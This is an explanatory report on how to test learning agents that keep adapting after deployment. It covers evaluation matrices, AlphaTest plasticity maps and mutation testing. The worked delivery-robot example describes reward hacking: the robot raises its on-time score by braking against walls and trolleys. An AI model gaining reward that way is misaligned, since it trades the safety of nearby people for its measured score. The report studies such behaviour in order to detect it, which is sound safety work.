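# Testing whether deployed learning agents adapt safely when their environment changes

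## What would it mean for a deployed agent to adapt safely?

A deployed learning agent observes its surroundings, chooses actions to reach a goal, and keeps changing its behaviour after release in response to what happens in use. Recommendation systems, robots, code-completion tools and office assistants built on language models can all work this way. This learning can help an agent keep up with a changing world without its developers having to update it. But it can also lead the agent to behaviour that scores well and breaks a safety requirement, and the pre-release tests were run before the agent learned that behaviour.

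One example of an agent is a robot that delivers parcels along office corridors. Its policy is the rule that turns camera images and wheel readings into a speed and a direction. In modern systems this rule is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. The robot's reward is the number that training is meant to increase, such as one point for each parcel delivered on time. In reinforcement learning, the robot learns by trial and error. It drives, a program records the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make choices that came before a high reward more likely.

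The robot earns a point for each parcel it delivers on time, even if it hit a trolley on the way. Safety researchers therefore keep a separate count of violations, called the cost. In this building, a violation is any hard contact with a person, a wall or a trolley. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) does the same for simulated running robots. The reward grows with forward speed, and the cost rises by one for every time step above a speed limit.

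Then the cleaners switch to a new floor polish and the tiles turn slippery. Most deployed agents would not learn from this. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, describe the usual practice as "train-then-fix", in which developers train a policy, freeze it at release, and retrain it only after its performance drops. Until then, a frozen agent can keep failing in the same way. Balloch (2024), in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, notes that researchers found a strategy that beat KataGo, an open-source Go program, in 14 of 15 games, and the program did not adjust to it.

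A few systems do keep learning after deployment. Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers and handles more than 400 million requests a day, takes an hour and a half to two hours to release a new version and collect user data for the next update. The ride-hailing company Lyft has matched drivers to riders with a system that learns from each match. Behdin and colleagues want many more agents to work like this. They address the objection that engineers can test a frozen policy exhaustively and catalogue its failures, which is hard to do with a policy that keeps changing. They reply that the environment changes anyway, so a frozen policy either gets worse or needs a human to fix it, and both carry risks. In their small simulation, a fixed policy for controlling a pendulum fails as rust increases friction in the joint, while a policy that keeps learning continues to work.

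That answer is correct but incomplete. A robot that has stopped learning is unsafe on slippery tiles, but one that keeps learning isn't necessarily safe either. Cursor Tab's 28% higher acceptance rate and Lyft's additional $30 million a year don't show that learning is safe, because they measure what the learning was meant to improve and not any harm it caused.

### What can change, and how an agent can change in response

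*A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the most general version of the problem as an environment where every component can change over time: the possible situations, the available actions, the reward, how the world responds, and what the agent can see. Test suites usually vary only a few of these. Sorting shifts into four kinds helps a safety evaluator.

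- A shift in dynamics changes how the world responds to the same action. The robot brakes as it always has and slides two metres further.
- A shift in observations changes what the agent sees while the world works as before. Glare from the polish hides a glass door from the camera.
- A shift in task or reward changes what people want done. The office manager now wants hot lunches delivered ahead of parcels.
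- A shift in rules changes what the agent may do. The building lowers the speed limit near the lifts.

One event can cause several of these shifts at once, as the polish does. The agent can also cause them. For example, each match that Lyft's system makes moves a driver across the city, which affects its next choice. Unlike the other shifts, a rule shift may not affect the reward. If the robot still earns one point for each parcel delivered on time, nothing in its experience gives it a reason to slow down near the lifts unless somebody feeds the cost back into its training. Rule shifts have also had little testing. The formal problem that Coursey and colleagues define allows costs and limits to change from task to task, but in all three of their test environments the safety rule stays the same while the robot's body or job changes.

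An agent adapts when its experience after the shift changes it in a lasting way. It can change its weights by training further on that experience, or it can keep its weights and change the notes in its memory, the tools it calls or the steps of its workflow. The second way matters most for agents built on language models. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Always-On Agents* that such an agent can adapt over time without any weight update, by saving and reusing experience. They argue that this undermines the common argument that an agent is safe if, on each task, its current instructions are clean and its current tool calls are authorised. A skill that the agent saved after one success can run again in a situation it no longer fits. If the delivery robot had stored the note "east corridor: full speed" while the tiles were dry, the note would still be in its memory after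 the tiles were polished.

### Why testing a frozen policy is not enough

The easiest experiment is to put the finished policy on the slippery floor with learning switched off and count the parcels. This is worth doing, and it measures robustness, which is how well the agent's existing behaviour carries over to new conditions. Developers can often improve robustness in advance by training the agent on many variations of a scene. But because the agent doesn't learn during the experiment, the result provides no information about what it would learn.

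Balloch measures robustness and adaptation separately. Robustness is the gap between the agent's best performance before the change and its performance afterwards without adaptation. The measures of adaptation are the score after one more episode, the level at which performance settles, and the number of interactions needed to reach that level. A robot that drops from delivering 95 of every 100 parcels on time to 40, then recovers within a day, is less robust than one that drops to 70 and stays there, but it adapts better.

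One of Balloch's test worlds shows the difference. An agent crosses a grid to reach a goal, and touching lava ends the attempt. Then the lava becomes harmless, which opens a shorter route. A frozen policy keeps walking around the lava and performs as well as before, so it would pass a robustness test. Some of the learning algorithms that Balloch compared found the shortcut and others never did, but a test of frozen policies could not have distinguished them. Such a test would also miss a robot that copes passably at first and then learns to stop itself by running into walls.

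### The evaluation matrix

To detect learning, an evaluator has to test the agent repeatedly, on old tasks as well as new ones. *From a Prompt to Repertoires* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) records the results in a matrix. The agent learns a series of tasks in stages, and before the first stage and after each stage, the evaluator pauses the learning and tests the agent on all the tasks. A(t,i) is the score on task i after learning stage t, with t = 0 meaning before any of this learning. Each row shows one version of the agent's scores on all tasks, and each column shows the scores on one task over time. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same matrix for language models and allows any kind of update, whether new weights, an edited prompt, a write to external memory, or no change. The same test can therefore be used for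 the two ways of adapting.

Suppose the robot learns to drive on dry tiles, then on slippery tiles, then on a loading ramp. The invented scores below are on-time deliveries per hundred.

| Tested after | Dry tiles | Slippery tiles | Ramp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 0 (as delivered) | 60 | 30 | 20 |
| Stage 1 (dry tiles) | 95 | 40 | 25 |
| Stage 2 (slippery tiles) | 90 | 85 | 35 |
| Stage 3 (ramp) | 70 | 75 | 80 |

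Plasticity, the ability to learn something new from further experience, is the gain on the current task during its own stage:

plasticity at stage t = A(t,t) − A(t−1,t)

For the slippery tiles this is 85 − 40 = 45 points, and for the ramp 80 − 35 = 45. The comparison starts from the row just above, and not from row 0, because learning on dry tiles had already lifted the slippery score from 30 to 40. Harrington and colleagues count that head start separately, as forward transfer. (Plasticity can itself wear away over long training.)

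Stability, the ability to keep what was learned earlier, is the average change on all earlier tasks during the same stage:

stability at stage t = the mean of A(t,i) − A(t−1,i) over tasks i = 1 to t−1

At stage 2 there is one earlier task, so stability is 90 − 95 = −5. At stage 3 there are two, so stability is the mean of 70 − 90 and 75 − 85, which is −15. A negative value means forgetting on average. Because stability measures the change over one stage at a time, slow losses can go unnoticed. Pan and colleagues give a forgetting score that subtracts the agent's score on a task at the end of the whole series from its score just after learning that task. For dry tiles, this is 95 − 70 = 25 points.

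An average can also make a large loss on one task look like a moderate loss on several. Liu and colleagues adapted a language model to tool use, then financial questions, then biology questions. One method they tested, GEPA, rewrites the model's instructions without changing its weights. At the biology stage, its stability score, the average change on the two earlier tasks, was −11.82 points. The tool-use score had risen by 1.46 points, while the finance score had fallen by 25.10, back to near where it began. Liu and colleagues warn about this offsetting and report the individual scores too. Their result also shows that an agent can forget even when its weights are fixed.

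### A second matrix for cost

To measure safety, which these numbers don't cover, the evaluator uses the same test drives to fill in a second matrix of the same shape, C(t,i). The example below, also invented, gives the robot's hard contacts per hundred deliveries.

| Tested after | Dry tiles | Slippery tiles | Ramp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 0 (as delivered) | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Stage 1 (dry tiles) | 1 | 6 | 5 |
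| Stage 2 (slippery tiles) | 4 | 14 | 9 |
| Stage 3 (ramp) | 1 | 5 | 2 |

Stage 2 looks like a clear success in the first matrix, but the second shows that contacts more than double on slippery tiles, from 6 to 14, and rise from 1 to 4 on dry tiles. The robot has learned to hold its speed and use its bumper for the last of the braking. This is reward hacking, a rise in the measured reward by a route the designers did not intend. In Stage 3, the robot learns to creep on the ramp and then creeps everywhere, so its scores on the two older floors fall by an average of 15 points, while its contacts there fall by an average of 6. An evaluator with only the first matrix would therefore approve the Stage 2 update, even though it made the robot hit things more often.

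Coursey and colleagues found the same conflict with a simulated four-legged robot that loses and regains its legs. They added a penalty to a standard learning algorithm for changing weights that had mattered on earlier tasks. Reward rose from about 3,282 to 3,645, forgetting decreased, and total cost rose from about 9,181 to 11,062, though costs varied so much across the five runs that the rise in cost is weak evidence. There was a much clearer change in the opposite direction when they also subtracted violations from the reward during training, with cost falling to 312 and reward to 2,690.

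Some of this conflict is built into the test, because speed raises both the reward and the cost. A robot that can barely run will seldom break a speed limit, and in the two-legged version of the test, one method had a fairly low cost mainly because it had failed to learn the task. A cost matrix without a score matrix would make that method look better than it is.

### What happens between the rows

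Both matrices record behavior only at the end of each stage, so they leave out what happens during it. If a robot crashes into trolleys during its first morning on the new polish but drives well that afternoon, its row can still show no crashes.

For some time, evaluators overlooked temporary drops in performance during adaptation. De Lange and colleagues (2022), in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, tested learners throughout training on seven benchmarks and found that several leading methods lost much of their performance on old tasks as soon as a new one began, and often regained it later. They called this drop the stability gap and found that it grew as successive tasks became less alike. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) attributes the oversight to measuring performance only after training on the new data has converged, and reports that the gap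 appears even when the learner keeps practising on all of its old data. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) also distinguishes the temporary drop from final forgetting, and shows that a gentler switch between tasks makes the drop much smaller.

Those experiments tracked task performance, and a temporary dip in accuracy may not matter much. But a temporary loss of safety can, because later recovery does not undo an injury. Coursey and colleagues saw such losses in a simulated arm that had to work around a coffee mug without tipping it. When the arm's task changed from closing a tap to pushing a button, one safety-trained method began to tip the mug far more, though the rule about the mug had not changed. It did so again when the button task returned.

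A test of safe adaptation therefore has to measure four things. For the robot's second stage they might come out like this.

| Measurement | Result for the slippery-floor stage |
|---|---|
| Performance after the shift | 85 punctual deliveries per hundred on slippery tiles, up from 40 |
| Performance in the old environment | 90 per hundred on dry tiles, down from 95 |
| Violations during adjustment | 31 hard contacts in the first hundred deliveries on the new polish |
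| Violations afterwards | 14 per hundred on slippery tiles and 4 on dry, up from 6 and 1 |

The last two need separate counts. Coursey and colleagues' main safety measure adds up every violation during training, so a burst at the switch and a steady trickle later can give the same total. Only their plots over time distinguish the two. To count them separately, the evaluator must decide when adjustment ends. If the agent settles, the evaluator can wait until its score levels off. If the agent never stops learning, there is no such point, so the evaluator has to fix the adjustment window before the test starts. Otherwise, any later violation can be attributed to adjustment.

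The building's owner decides how many contacts are too many. If the limit is five per hundred, the robot passes on dry tiles but fails on slippery ones, even with its 45-point gain. Its learning has moved it toward behaviour that breaks the safety requirement, which is unsafe drift regardless of how the reward changes.

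## How can software testing map the changes an agent can adapt to?

The slippery-floor test covers one change of one size. Before letting the robot learn in the building, its owner would also want to know how slippery a floor and how heavy a parcel it can learn to cope with. Testing every combination of floor and parcel weight would take too long, because a copy of the robot would have to practise under each one. Software testers have the same problem with ordinary programs, which accept far more inputs than anyone can try. One answer is to search for the boundary between the inputs a program handles and those it doesn't.

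In *Testing the Plasticity of Reinforcement Learning Based Systems*, Biagiola and Tonella (2022) look for the boundary between changes a learning agent can adapt to and changes it can't. Their open-source tool, AlphaTest, changes a simulator's settings, trains the agent further in the changed world, and maps the changes the agent adapted to. It also checks whether the agent can still do its job in the original world. Earlier tests of reinforcement-learning agents mostly ran a fixed policy under new conditions, which measures robustness rather than adaptation.

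### What the tester supplies

Biagiola and Tonella explain their tool with CartPole, a standard practice task. A pole is hinged to the top of a cart on a track, and the agent pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole upright. The agent earns one point per time step, up to 500. An attempt, called an episode, ends early if the pole tips more than 15 degrees or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre. The task counts as solved when the agent averages at least 475 points over 100 episodes.

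The tester supplies a trained agent, a simulator, and a range for each setting that might change. In a cart-pole example, the cart's mass can rise from 1.0 to 10.0 and the pole's mass from 0.1 to 4.0. The agent originally trained with both masses at their lowest values.

The tester also writes two pass conditions. The adaptation condition sets a minimum score in the changed world, here 380 points (20% below 475). The regression condition sets a minimum score back in the original world, here 450 points (about 5% below 475).

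Chance plays a large part in reinforcement learning, so an agent may adapt to a heavier pole on one run and fail on the next. AlphaTest therefore trains several copies of the agent in each changed environment (three, in most of the experiments). The share of copies that meet the adaptation condition is the adaptation probability. If it is above 0.5, AlphaTest counts the adaptation as successful. It then returns each successful copy to the original environment, with learning switched off, and the share that now falls short there is the regression probability. In terms of the evaluation matrix, AlphaTest produces two scores for each of many possible changes, one in the new environment and one in the original.

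### How the search works

AlphaTest begins by choosing a step size for each setting. It doubles the setting, or halves it if smaller values are harder, until the original agent, with no further training, fails. The tool uses this quick check only to decide how far apart to place the worlds it will try. In the example, the cart's mass grows by a factor of 2 and the pole's by a factor of 4, giving cart masses of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 10 and pole masses of 0.1, 0.4, 1.6 and 4.0. These make 20 combinations, the original world and 19 new ones.

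AlphaTest then runs an exponential search, so called because the settings grow by multiplication. It picks an untried combination of settings, trains the agent in that environment, and repeats until the agent fails to adapt.

A binary search then closes in on the boundary. It starts with the failed world and the original one, where the agent succeeds. It takes either of them, moves one setting halfway towards its value in the other, and trains the agent in the resulting world. If the agent adapts, this new world replaces the successful one, and otherwise it replaces the failed one. The search continues until the two are close together by this measure:

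distance = (1/n) × the sum over all settings i of |pᵢ − qᵢ| / ((|pᵢ| + |qᵢ|) / 2)

Here n is the number of settings, and pᵢ and qᵢ are the values of setting i in the two worlds. The formula divides each difference by the average of the two values, then averages the results. When the distance is no more than a threshold ε chosen by the tester, the two worlds form a frontier pair, meaning that they are close neighbours but the agent adapts successfully in one and fails in the other. AlphaTest repeats both searches until it has dealt with every combination.

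AlphaTest avoids much of the training by using a rule called dominance. One world dominates another if it is at least as hard in every setting and harder in at least one. If the agent has failed to adapt to a heavy cart with a heavy pole, AlphaTest also counts it as failing when both are heavier still. If the agent has adapted, AlphaTest counts it as adapting to anything lighter. It doesn't train the agent again in either case. Biagiola and Tonella estimate that their searches would have taken about 250% more time on average without this rule.

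### A worked example

Biagiola and Tonella illustrate a few steps of the search on CartPole, using hypothetical training results. A pair of numbers represents each environment, first the cart's mass and then the pole's.

| World | Copies that adapt | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| (4.0, 1.6) | 3 of 3 | AlphaTest assumes success in lighter worlds, such as (2.0, 0.4) |
| (10.0, 4.0) | 0 of 3 | The exponential search ends with a failure |
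| (5.5, 4.0) | 1 of 3 | Halving the gap in cart mass gives a new failed world |
| (5.5, 2.05) | 2 of 3 | Halving the gap in pole mass gives a new successful world |

After the third step, the failed world (5.5, 4.0) is still 1.64 away from the original world, (1.0, 0.1). This is above the example's threshold of 0.5, so the search continues to (5.5, 2.05). The carts in the last two worlds have the same mass, so their fraction is 0. The pole masses differ by 1.95 and average 3.025, which gives a fraction of 0.64. The distance is the average of the two fractions, 0.32. This is below 0.5, so (5.5, 4.0) and (5.5, 2.05) are a frontier pair.

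This pair locates the boundary only roughly. The pole is almost twice as heavy in one world as in the other, and the distance looks small partly because the formula's average includes a setting that did not change. The search would need three or four more halvings to meet a threshold of 0.05, which Biagiola and Tonella mention as a small relative change.

The evidence for the boundary is also thin, since the two worlds differ by a single successful run. If the agent's true chance of adapting were exactly one half in both, each world would be equally likely to land on either side of the threshold, and this same pattern of failure with the heavier pole and success with the lighter one would occur a quarter of the time. More runs help but take longer. When the experimenters used five copies per world instead of three, search time rose by 71% and the standard error of their main result fell by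 48% on average, although almost half of that fall comes simply from dividing by the square root of a larger number of runs.

### From frontier pairs to a map

AlphaTest turns scattered results into a map by laying a grid over the chosen range, usually with 100 cells along each side, and entering each adaptation probability in the matching cell. It then fills each empty cell that has filled neighbours with their average, and repeats this until the grid is full. In the CartPole example, a cell near (6.0, 2.2) has two filled neighbours, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, so it gets 0.45, which is almost on the boundary. A second grid holds the regression probabilities.

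Two numbers summarise the grids:

adaptation volume = cells where the agent adapts / all cells

anti-regression volume = cells where the agent adapts and still passes in the original world / cells where the agent adapts

High values are good for both. For two settings, the tester also gets two coloured maps. For three or four settings, AlphaTest groups the frontier pairs into clusters and builds a decision tree that shows which settings distinguish the clusters.

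The adaptation volume depends on the range the tester chose. If the tester doubles the maximum pole mass and the agent fails everywhere in the added area, the volume halves, although the agent is the same. The anti-regression volume covers only the region where the agent adapts, so it can be high even for an agent that adapts almost nowhere. In the largest test of Acrobot, a task about swinging a two-part arm upwards, one agent adapted in 0.004% of the grid but had an anti-regression volume of 1.00 because it kept its old skill in all of that area.

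### What the experiments found

Biagiola and Tonella tested agents from three widely used learning algorithms. PPO adjusts the policy directly, mainly from recent experience, and limits the size of each adjustment. DQN learns to estimate how much reward each action will bring, partly from a store of past experience. SAC combines features of both approaches and also uses stored experience. The researchers changed some settings to suit continued learning, such as keeping the stored experience from the original training and making PPO's adjustments smaller. The maps therefore depend on the learning algorithm and these settings as well as on the agent.

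The experiments used four simulated control tasks: CartPole, Pendulum (swinging a pole upright), MountainCar (driving a weak car out of a valley by rocking back and forth) and Acrobot. In the main comparison, two settings changed in each task, such as the pole's length and the cart's friction in CartPole. Each copy could train for up to half as long as its original training. The experiments allowed the agent to lose up to 20% of its original score under the adaptation condition and up to 5% under the regression condition.

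The experimenters also ran a random search as a baseline. It picks a world at random, trains the agent there and in a few neighbouring worlds, and checks whether any neighbour gives the opposite result. The table gives averages over five repetitions, with volumes as percentages.

| Task and algorithm | Frontier pairs, AlphaTest | Frontier pairs, random search | Adaptation volume | Anti-regression volume |
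|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, PPO | 5.6 | 0.8 | 29% | 95% |
| CartPole, SAC | 6.0 | 0.6 | 12% | 86% |
| CartPole, DQN | 5.8 | 6.6 | 27% | 76% |
| Pendulum, PPO | 14.0 | 3.4 | 3.0% | 80% |
| Pendulum, SAC | 8.0 | 0.4 | 5.0% | 85% |
| Pendulum, DQN | 17.0 | 4.0 | 1.4% | 88% |
| MountainCar, PPO | 15.0 | 4.0 | 1.0% | 55% |
| MountainCar, SAC | 43.6 | 7.2 | 0.2% | 82% |
| MountainCar, DQN | 50.4 | 8.0 | 0.4% | 80% |
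| Acrobot, PPO | 19.0 | 1.2 | 1.0% | 100% |
| Acrobot, SAC | 11.0 | 0.8 | 0.9% | 93% |
| Acrobot, DQN | 15.0 | 0.8 | 0.9% | 100% |

AlphaTest found significantly more frontier pairs than random search in 11 of the 12 cases. The exception was DQN on CartPole, where random search found slightly more pairs and spread them more widely. Random search also sampled somewhat more worlds throughout, and AlphaTest's count includes worlds whose results it inferred by dominance, so AlphaTest usually did better with less training. This is good evidence that the search is efficient, but it doesn't show that the finished maps are accurate, because nobody compared them with a map in which the agent had trained in every cell.

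PPO has the largest adaptation volume in three of the four tasks, but some of its leads are too small to matter. On CartPole, PPO averaged 29% and DQN 27%, while PPO's standard deviation between repetitions was about 9 percentage points. On Acrobot, the three algorithms are almost equal.

The maps are more useful than the rankings. On CartPole, none of the agents adapted to a pole of length 4.0, eight times the original length, but all of them adapted to the highest friction in the range. An engineer would therefore worry about longer poles, not higher friction. In the example maps that Biagiola and Tonella show, DQN's successful region is larger than PPO's, but PPO copes more comfortably with some combinations of medium length and medium friction. PPO is the better choice if the agent will meet those conditions in use.

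MountainCar shows a trade-off. PPO adapted in 1.0% of the range, compared with 0.4% for DQN and 0.2% for SAC. But it kept its old skill in only 55% of the area where it adapted, and the others kept theirs in about 80%. Biagiola and Tonella suggest that DQN and SAC forget less because they go on learning from stored experience. (The percentages in the paper's prose for these differences don't match its table.)

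The trade-off between adapting and remembering looks weaker when the adaptation and anti-regression volumes are combined. Multiplying them gives the share of the whole range where an agent both adapts and remembers, which is still highest for PPO, at about 0.55%, compared with 0.32% for DQN and 0.16% for SAC. Some of PPO's forgetting may come from harder environments in which the other agents never adapted. On CartPole there was no trade-off, since PPO had the highest volume on both measures.

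More training made the conflict between adaptation and anti-regression clearer. For each task, the experimenters doubled the training budget of the algorithm with the smallest adaptation volume. In all four cases, adaptation volume rose, by 35% on average, and anti-regression volume fell, by 10% on average. The two effects were closest in size for SAC on MountainCar, where the extra training raised adaptation volume by 23% and lowered anti-regression volume by 21%.

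### What the maps miss

All these results depend on reward alone, and an average of 380 points on CartPole can include some very bad episodes. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022) classifies the cart going past its limit on the track as a safety violation, because this could damage the equipment, but treats a fallen pole as normal. An agent that balances for all 500 steps in four episodes out of five and runs off the track in the fifth would still average at least 400 points and pass.

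The delivery robot would pass in the same way, because its 85 punctual deliveries on slippery tiles are well within 20% of its original 95 and its 14 hard contacts aren't counted. But Biagiola and Tonella let users add safety limits to the pass conditions. The tester would have to record violations as well as rewards, and then require, say, at least 76 punctual deliveries and at most five hard contacts per hundred. The successful region on the resulting map would probably be smaller, because it would exclude the area where the robot learns to deliver on time by hitting things. Readers can't infer that area from the published maps.

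AlphaTest also stops training too early to detect later drift. It tests each copy over 20 episodes after each fifth of the training budget, and ends the run as soon as the copy passes. A copy therefore has up to five chances, and can pass on one lucky batch of episodes. A robot that starts braking against walls an hour later would still pass. The regression check is run at the same point, so a deployed agent that keeps learning may forget more than the map indicates. A tester could instead train every copy for the whole budget and require it to pass all the later checks too, but this would give up the time saved by stopping early.

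The dominance rule causes a different problem when AlphaTest copies the regression result along with the adaptation result. An agent that adapts to a long pole can reasonably be expected to adapt to a shorter one, but forgetting does not follow the same order. Biagiola and Tonella found this themselves on CartPole, where DQN adapted to poles about 1.2 to 1.8 units long with little friction and then failed with its original pole, but showed no such regression in the surrounding area of the map. They call isolated areas where the agent regresses islands of regression.

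Suppose AlphaTest had first tried a pole of length 2.0 and found that the agent adapted without forgetting. It would then have assumed the same for a pole of length 1.5 and left that part of the island off the map. It could also find a regression at one length and wrongly assume that shorter poles cause one too. So the regression map depends partly on the order in which the tool tries the worlds. Using dominance only for adaptation would fix this, but the tool would then have to do much of the training it now skips, because measuring forgetting takes a trained copy of the agent.

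Even without islands, each map is based on little data. For PPO on CartPole, AlphaTest sampled 46 worlds on average and inferred the results for 28 of them, so a map of 10,000 cells is based on training in about 18 worlds. That may be enough to locate a smooth boundary, but the map would not show a small dangerous region between two sampled points.

Each of those training runs also starts from a copy of the original agent, so the map only covers single changes from the original environment. It can't show whether a robot that has already adapted to four kinds of polish will adapt to a fifth, or whether slow wear is easier to handle than a sudden change. It also doesn't explain why an agent failed, which could be because of too little time, too little exploration or a reduced ability to learn.

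The method suits only changes to settings that have a numerical range and a direction in which the task gets harder, such as floor friction or perhaps the amount of glare on a camera. It does not suit a change such as a new rule against using the lifts. Computing time also limits the method. The agents in these experiments originally took one to four minutes to train, yet the longest search, with four settings in Acrobot, took 27 hours. The search for PPO in CartPole covered 18 worlds and required 54 training runs. If the delivery robot needed a day for each run, the same search would take almost two months on one machine.

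### Searching for the failures of one policy

An average score can also hide the situations in which a policy fails. Other testing methods search for those situations directly. They test a frozen policy, so they cannot map adaptation, but a tester can run them before and after an update.

*Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (Tappler et al., 2022) describes a search program that tries actions in the simulator, without using the agent, until it finds a route to the goal. Whenever the program reaches an unsafe state, it goes back and tries something else. The places where it had to turn back reveal boundary states, in which the agent can still stay safe but a wrong action may make harm certain. If the simulator involves chance, the program repeats each action so that it doesn't miss a rare outcome. It needs 22 repetitions to have a 90% chance of seeing an outcome that occurs one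 time in ten, because log(1 − 0.9) / log(1 − 0.1) is about 21.9.

Each test replays the route up to a boundary state and then hands control to the agent. The agent fails if it reaches an unsafe state within a set number of steps. Further tests begin slightly before or after the boundary state, or vary the last few actions before it. For the delivery robot, a test might begin with the robot moving at full speed toward a wall, with just enough room to stop.

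Tappler and colleagues tried this on agents that play the video game Super Mario Bros., where losing a life counts as a safety violation. They gave each agent 40 steps to get out of danger and ran each test ten times. An agent with only two possible moves failed about 10% of the basic tests, and one with a larger set of moves failed about 38%. Across agents and training stages, a higher reward usually went with fewer failures (a correlation of −0.7), partly because the game's reward includes a large penalty for losing a life. But the safest of the briefly trained agents had the lowest reward. The delivery robot's reward has no penalty for hitting a trolley, so its owner couldn't expect a higher reward to go with fewer collisions.

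Zolfagharian and colleagues instead start from the policy. Their tool, STARLA, searches for whole episodes in which the agent breaks a requirement, regardless of its reward. One example is a car that arrives sooner by ignoring stop signs. STARLA uses a genetic algorithm that starts with random episodes and repeatedly builds new candidates from the most promising ones. It favors episodes with a low reward, those in which the agent was unsure of its choice, and those that a separate prediction model rates as likely to be unsafe. It creates new candidates by joining parts of two episodes at points where the agent gives its possible actions similar values, or by slightly changing one state and letting the agent continue from there. Finally, it runs the best candidates to check that the agent really behaves as they show.

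In 6,941 CartPole episodes, STARLA found 2,861 unsafe ones on average, and random testing found 2,291. In 4,448 episodes of a version of MountainCar, the averages were 657 and 591. These gains are real but modest, and failures were easy to find in the CartPole agent, which kept the pole up for only 124 of 200 steps on average and was unsafe in a third of the random episodes. STARLA's approach would be most valuable for an agent that fails once in ten thousand episodes, but the experiment did not include one.

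### Testing the tests

If an updated agent passes every test, the update may be safe or the tests may be too easy. Mutation testing helps distinguish these cases. The tester deliberately creates a faulty version of the agent, called a mutant, and checks whether the tests detect the fault. Detecting it is called killing the mutant.

In *μPRL*, Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) apply this to reinforcement learning, using real programming faults. They examined 2,787 items from programming forums and code repositories, sorted the faults into 48 types, and derived 15 ways to introduce such faults on purpose. Their tool, μPRL, implements eight of them. For example, it can end training too soon or make the agent give the wrong weight to future rewards.

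The tool trains ten normal agents and ten mutants for each version of a fault, and pairs each mutant with the normal agent trained from the same random seed. It then runs the same kind of test on both. If the mutant fails more often, and a statistical test puts the probability of such a difference arising by chance below 5%, the tests have detected the fault in that pair. The mutation score is the average share of pairs in which the tests detect the fault. The tool leaves out mutants that fail almost everywhere, because any test would catch them, and mutants that behave like the normal agents.

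Thomas and colleagues compared easy tests with hard ones to see whether the score measures test quality. The easy tests used starting positions that the normal agent had handled by the widest margin. The hard tests used positions where a model predicted failure. In a simulated moon landing, with agents trained by PPO, the easy tests detected 8% of the faulty agents and the hard tests 73%. Among agents whose training had ended too soon, the easy tests detected none and the hard tests 70%. On CartPole with DQN, the easy tests detected 66% of the faulty agents and the hard tests 71%, because the normal agent was so weak that even easy tests could expose a worse one.

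The mutation score also depends on what counts as detecting, or "killing", a mutant. Tambon, Majdinasab and colleagues (2023), in *Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults*, compared several definitions of a kill and found that the choice could change whether a mutant counted as killed. A reported score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition was used.

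A tester could introduce faults into the training an agent does after release, for example by shrinking the store of past experience that helps the agent keep its old skills. If the regression tests still pass, they are probably too easy to detect forgetting. Thomas and colleagues include a change to the size of this store in their list of 15 faults, but it is not among the eight that μPRL can introduce. To test the safety checks, the tester could remove the penalty for hard contacts and see whether the contact count reveals the change.

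### What remains valid after an update

An AlphaTest map describes what the original agent can learn. Once the deployed agent has adapted, it starts its next round of learning from different weights, and the map no longer applies. A new map can reuse the ranges and pass conditions but needs new training runs. This is a serious limitation for an agent that learns every day, so the map is better suited to deciding whether to switch on learning at all than to checking each later update.

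| Method | What the tester supplies | What the tester learns | After the policy changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaTest | Agent, learning algorithm, ranges, pass conditions | Where the agent adapts and where it then forgets | The map expires; the ranges and conditions remain usable |
| Boundary-state tests | Simulator and a definition of "unsafe" | How often the policy fails when close to danger | The failure rates expire; the tests remain usable in the same environment |
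| STARLA | Policy, episodes from its training, safety requirements | Episodes in which the policy breaks a requirement | The list of failures and the prediction model expire; the starting situations are worth retrying |
| μPRL | Training program and a way of generating tests | The share of introduced faults that the tests detect | The score needs checking again if the agent's ability or its training method changes |

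Boundary-state tests last longest because they come from the environment, not the agent, but a change in the environment can invalidate them. A robot two metres from a wall may be able to stop on dry tiles. Once the floor is polished, it may have no way to avoid the wall, and then every policy fails the test. To compare the robot before and after it adapts to the polish, a tester has to search for boundary states again on the slippery floor and run both versions of the policy on the new tests.

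Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025), in *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, build tests meant to work for any policy. They run each candidate test on a group of different policies and discard it if none of them passes, since the test may be impossible. Otherwise, its difficulty is the share of policies that fail, so a test that four out of five policies fail scores 0.8. They also sort the tests by the behaviour they cause and keep the hardest of each kind, so that the final set doesn't consist of many versions of one problem. In four environments, the resulting tests exposed more weaknesses than tests chosen with a single policy. For a learning agent, the group could include earlier checkpoints. It would also need policies that learned in other ways, because otherwise a fair test could be discarded as impossible when every checkpoint fails it through a shared fault.

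Two papers extend regression testing to agents built on language models. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) evaluates a method for improving the software around such a model that rejects regressions throughout the search for improvements, not only at the end. *Self-Regression-Test* (2026) reports that existing testing methods transfer poorly to agents that revise their own saved skills. Snapshot tests compare new behaviour with a stored example, including the form of the output. An office assistant that rewords a correct answer could therefore fail such a test without having lost any ability, so its tester has to specify which parts of the behaviour must stay the same.

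## Can the agent still learn after long training?

Suppose the delivery robot has adapted to thirty floor finishes in two years, and the cleaners now try another. The earlier training may have reduced the robot's ability to learn. In this problem, called loss of plasticity, a network that has trained for a long time on changing data learns a new task more slowly or less well than a fresh network would. This differs from forgetting, because the robot could still drive well on all thirty old floors but be unable to learn the next one. The problem concerns agents that learn by changing their weights, since an agent that only adds notes to its memory keeps the same network.

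### The direct test

The evaluator trains two networks on the same new task, one starting from the robot's current weights and the other from random weights. Both have the same design, learning algorithm and amount of practice. The test takes place in a simulator because a network with random weights collides with things at first. The invented scores below are on-time deliveries per hundred on the new finish.

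| Network | Before practice | After 500 deliveries | After 2,000 deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 45 | 55 | 62 |
| Fresh | 5 | 50 | 84 |

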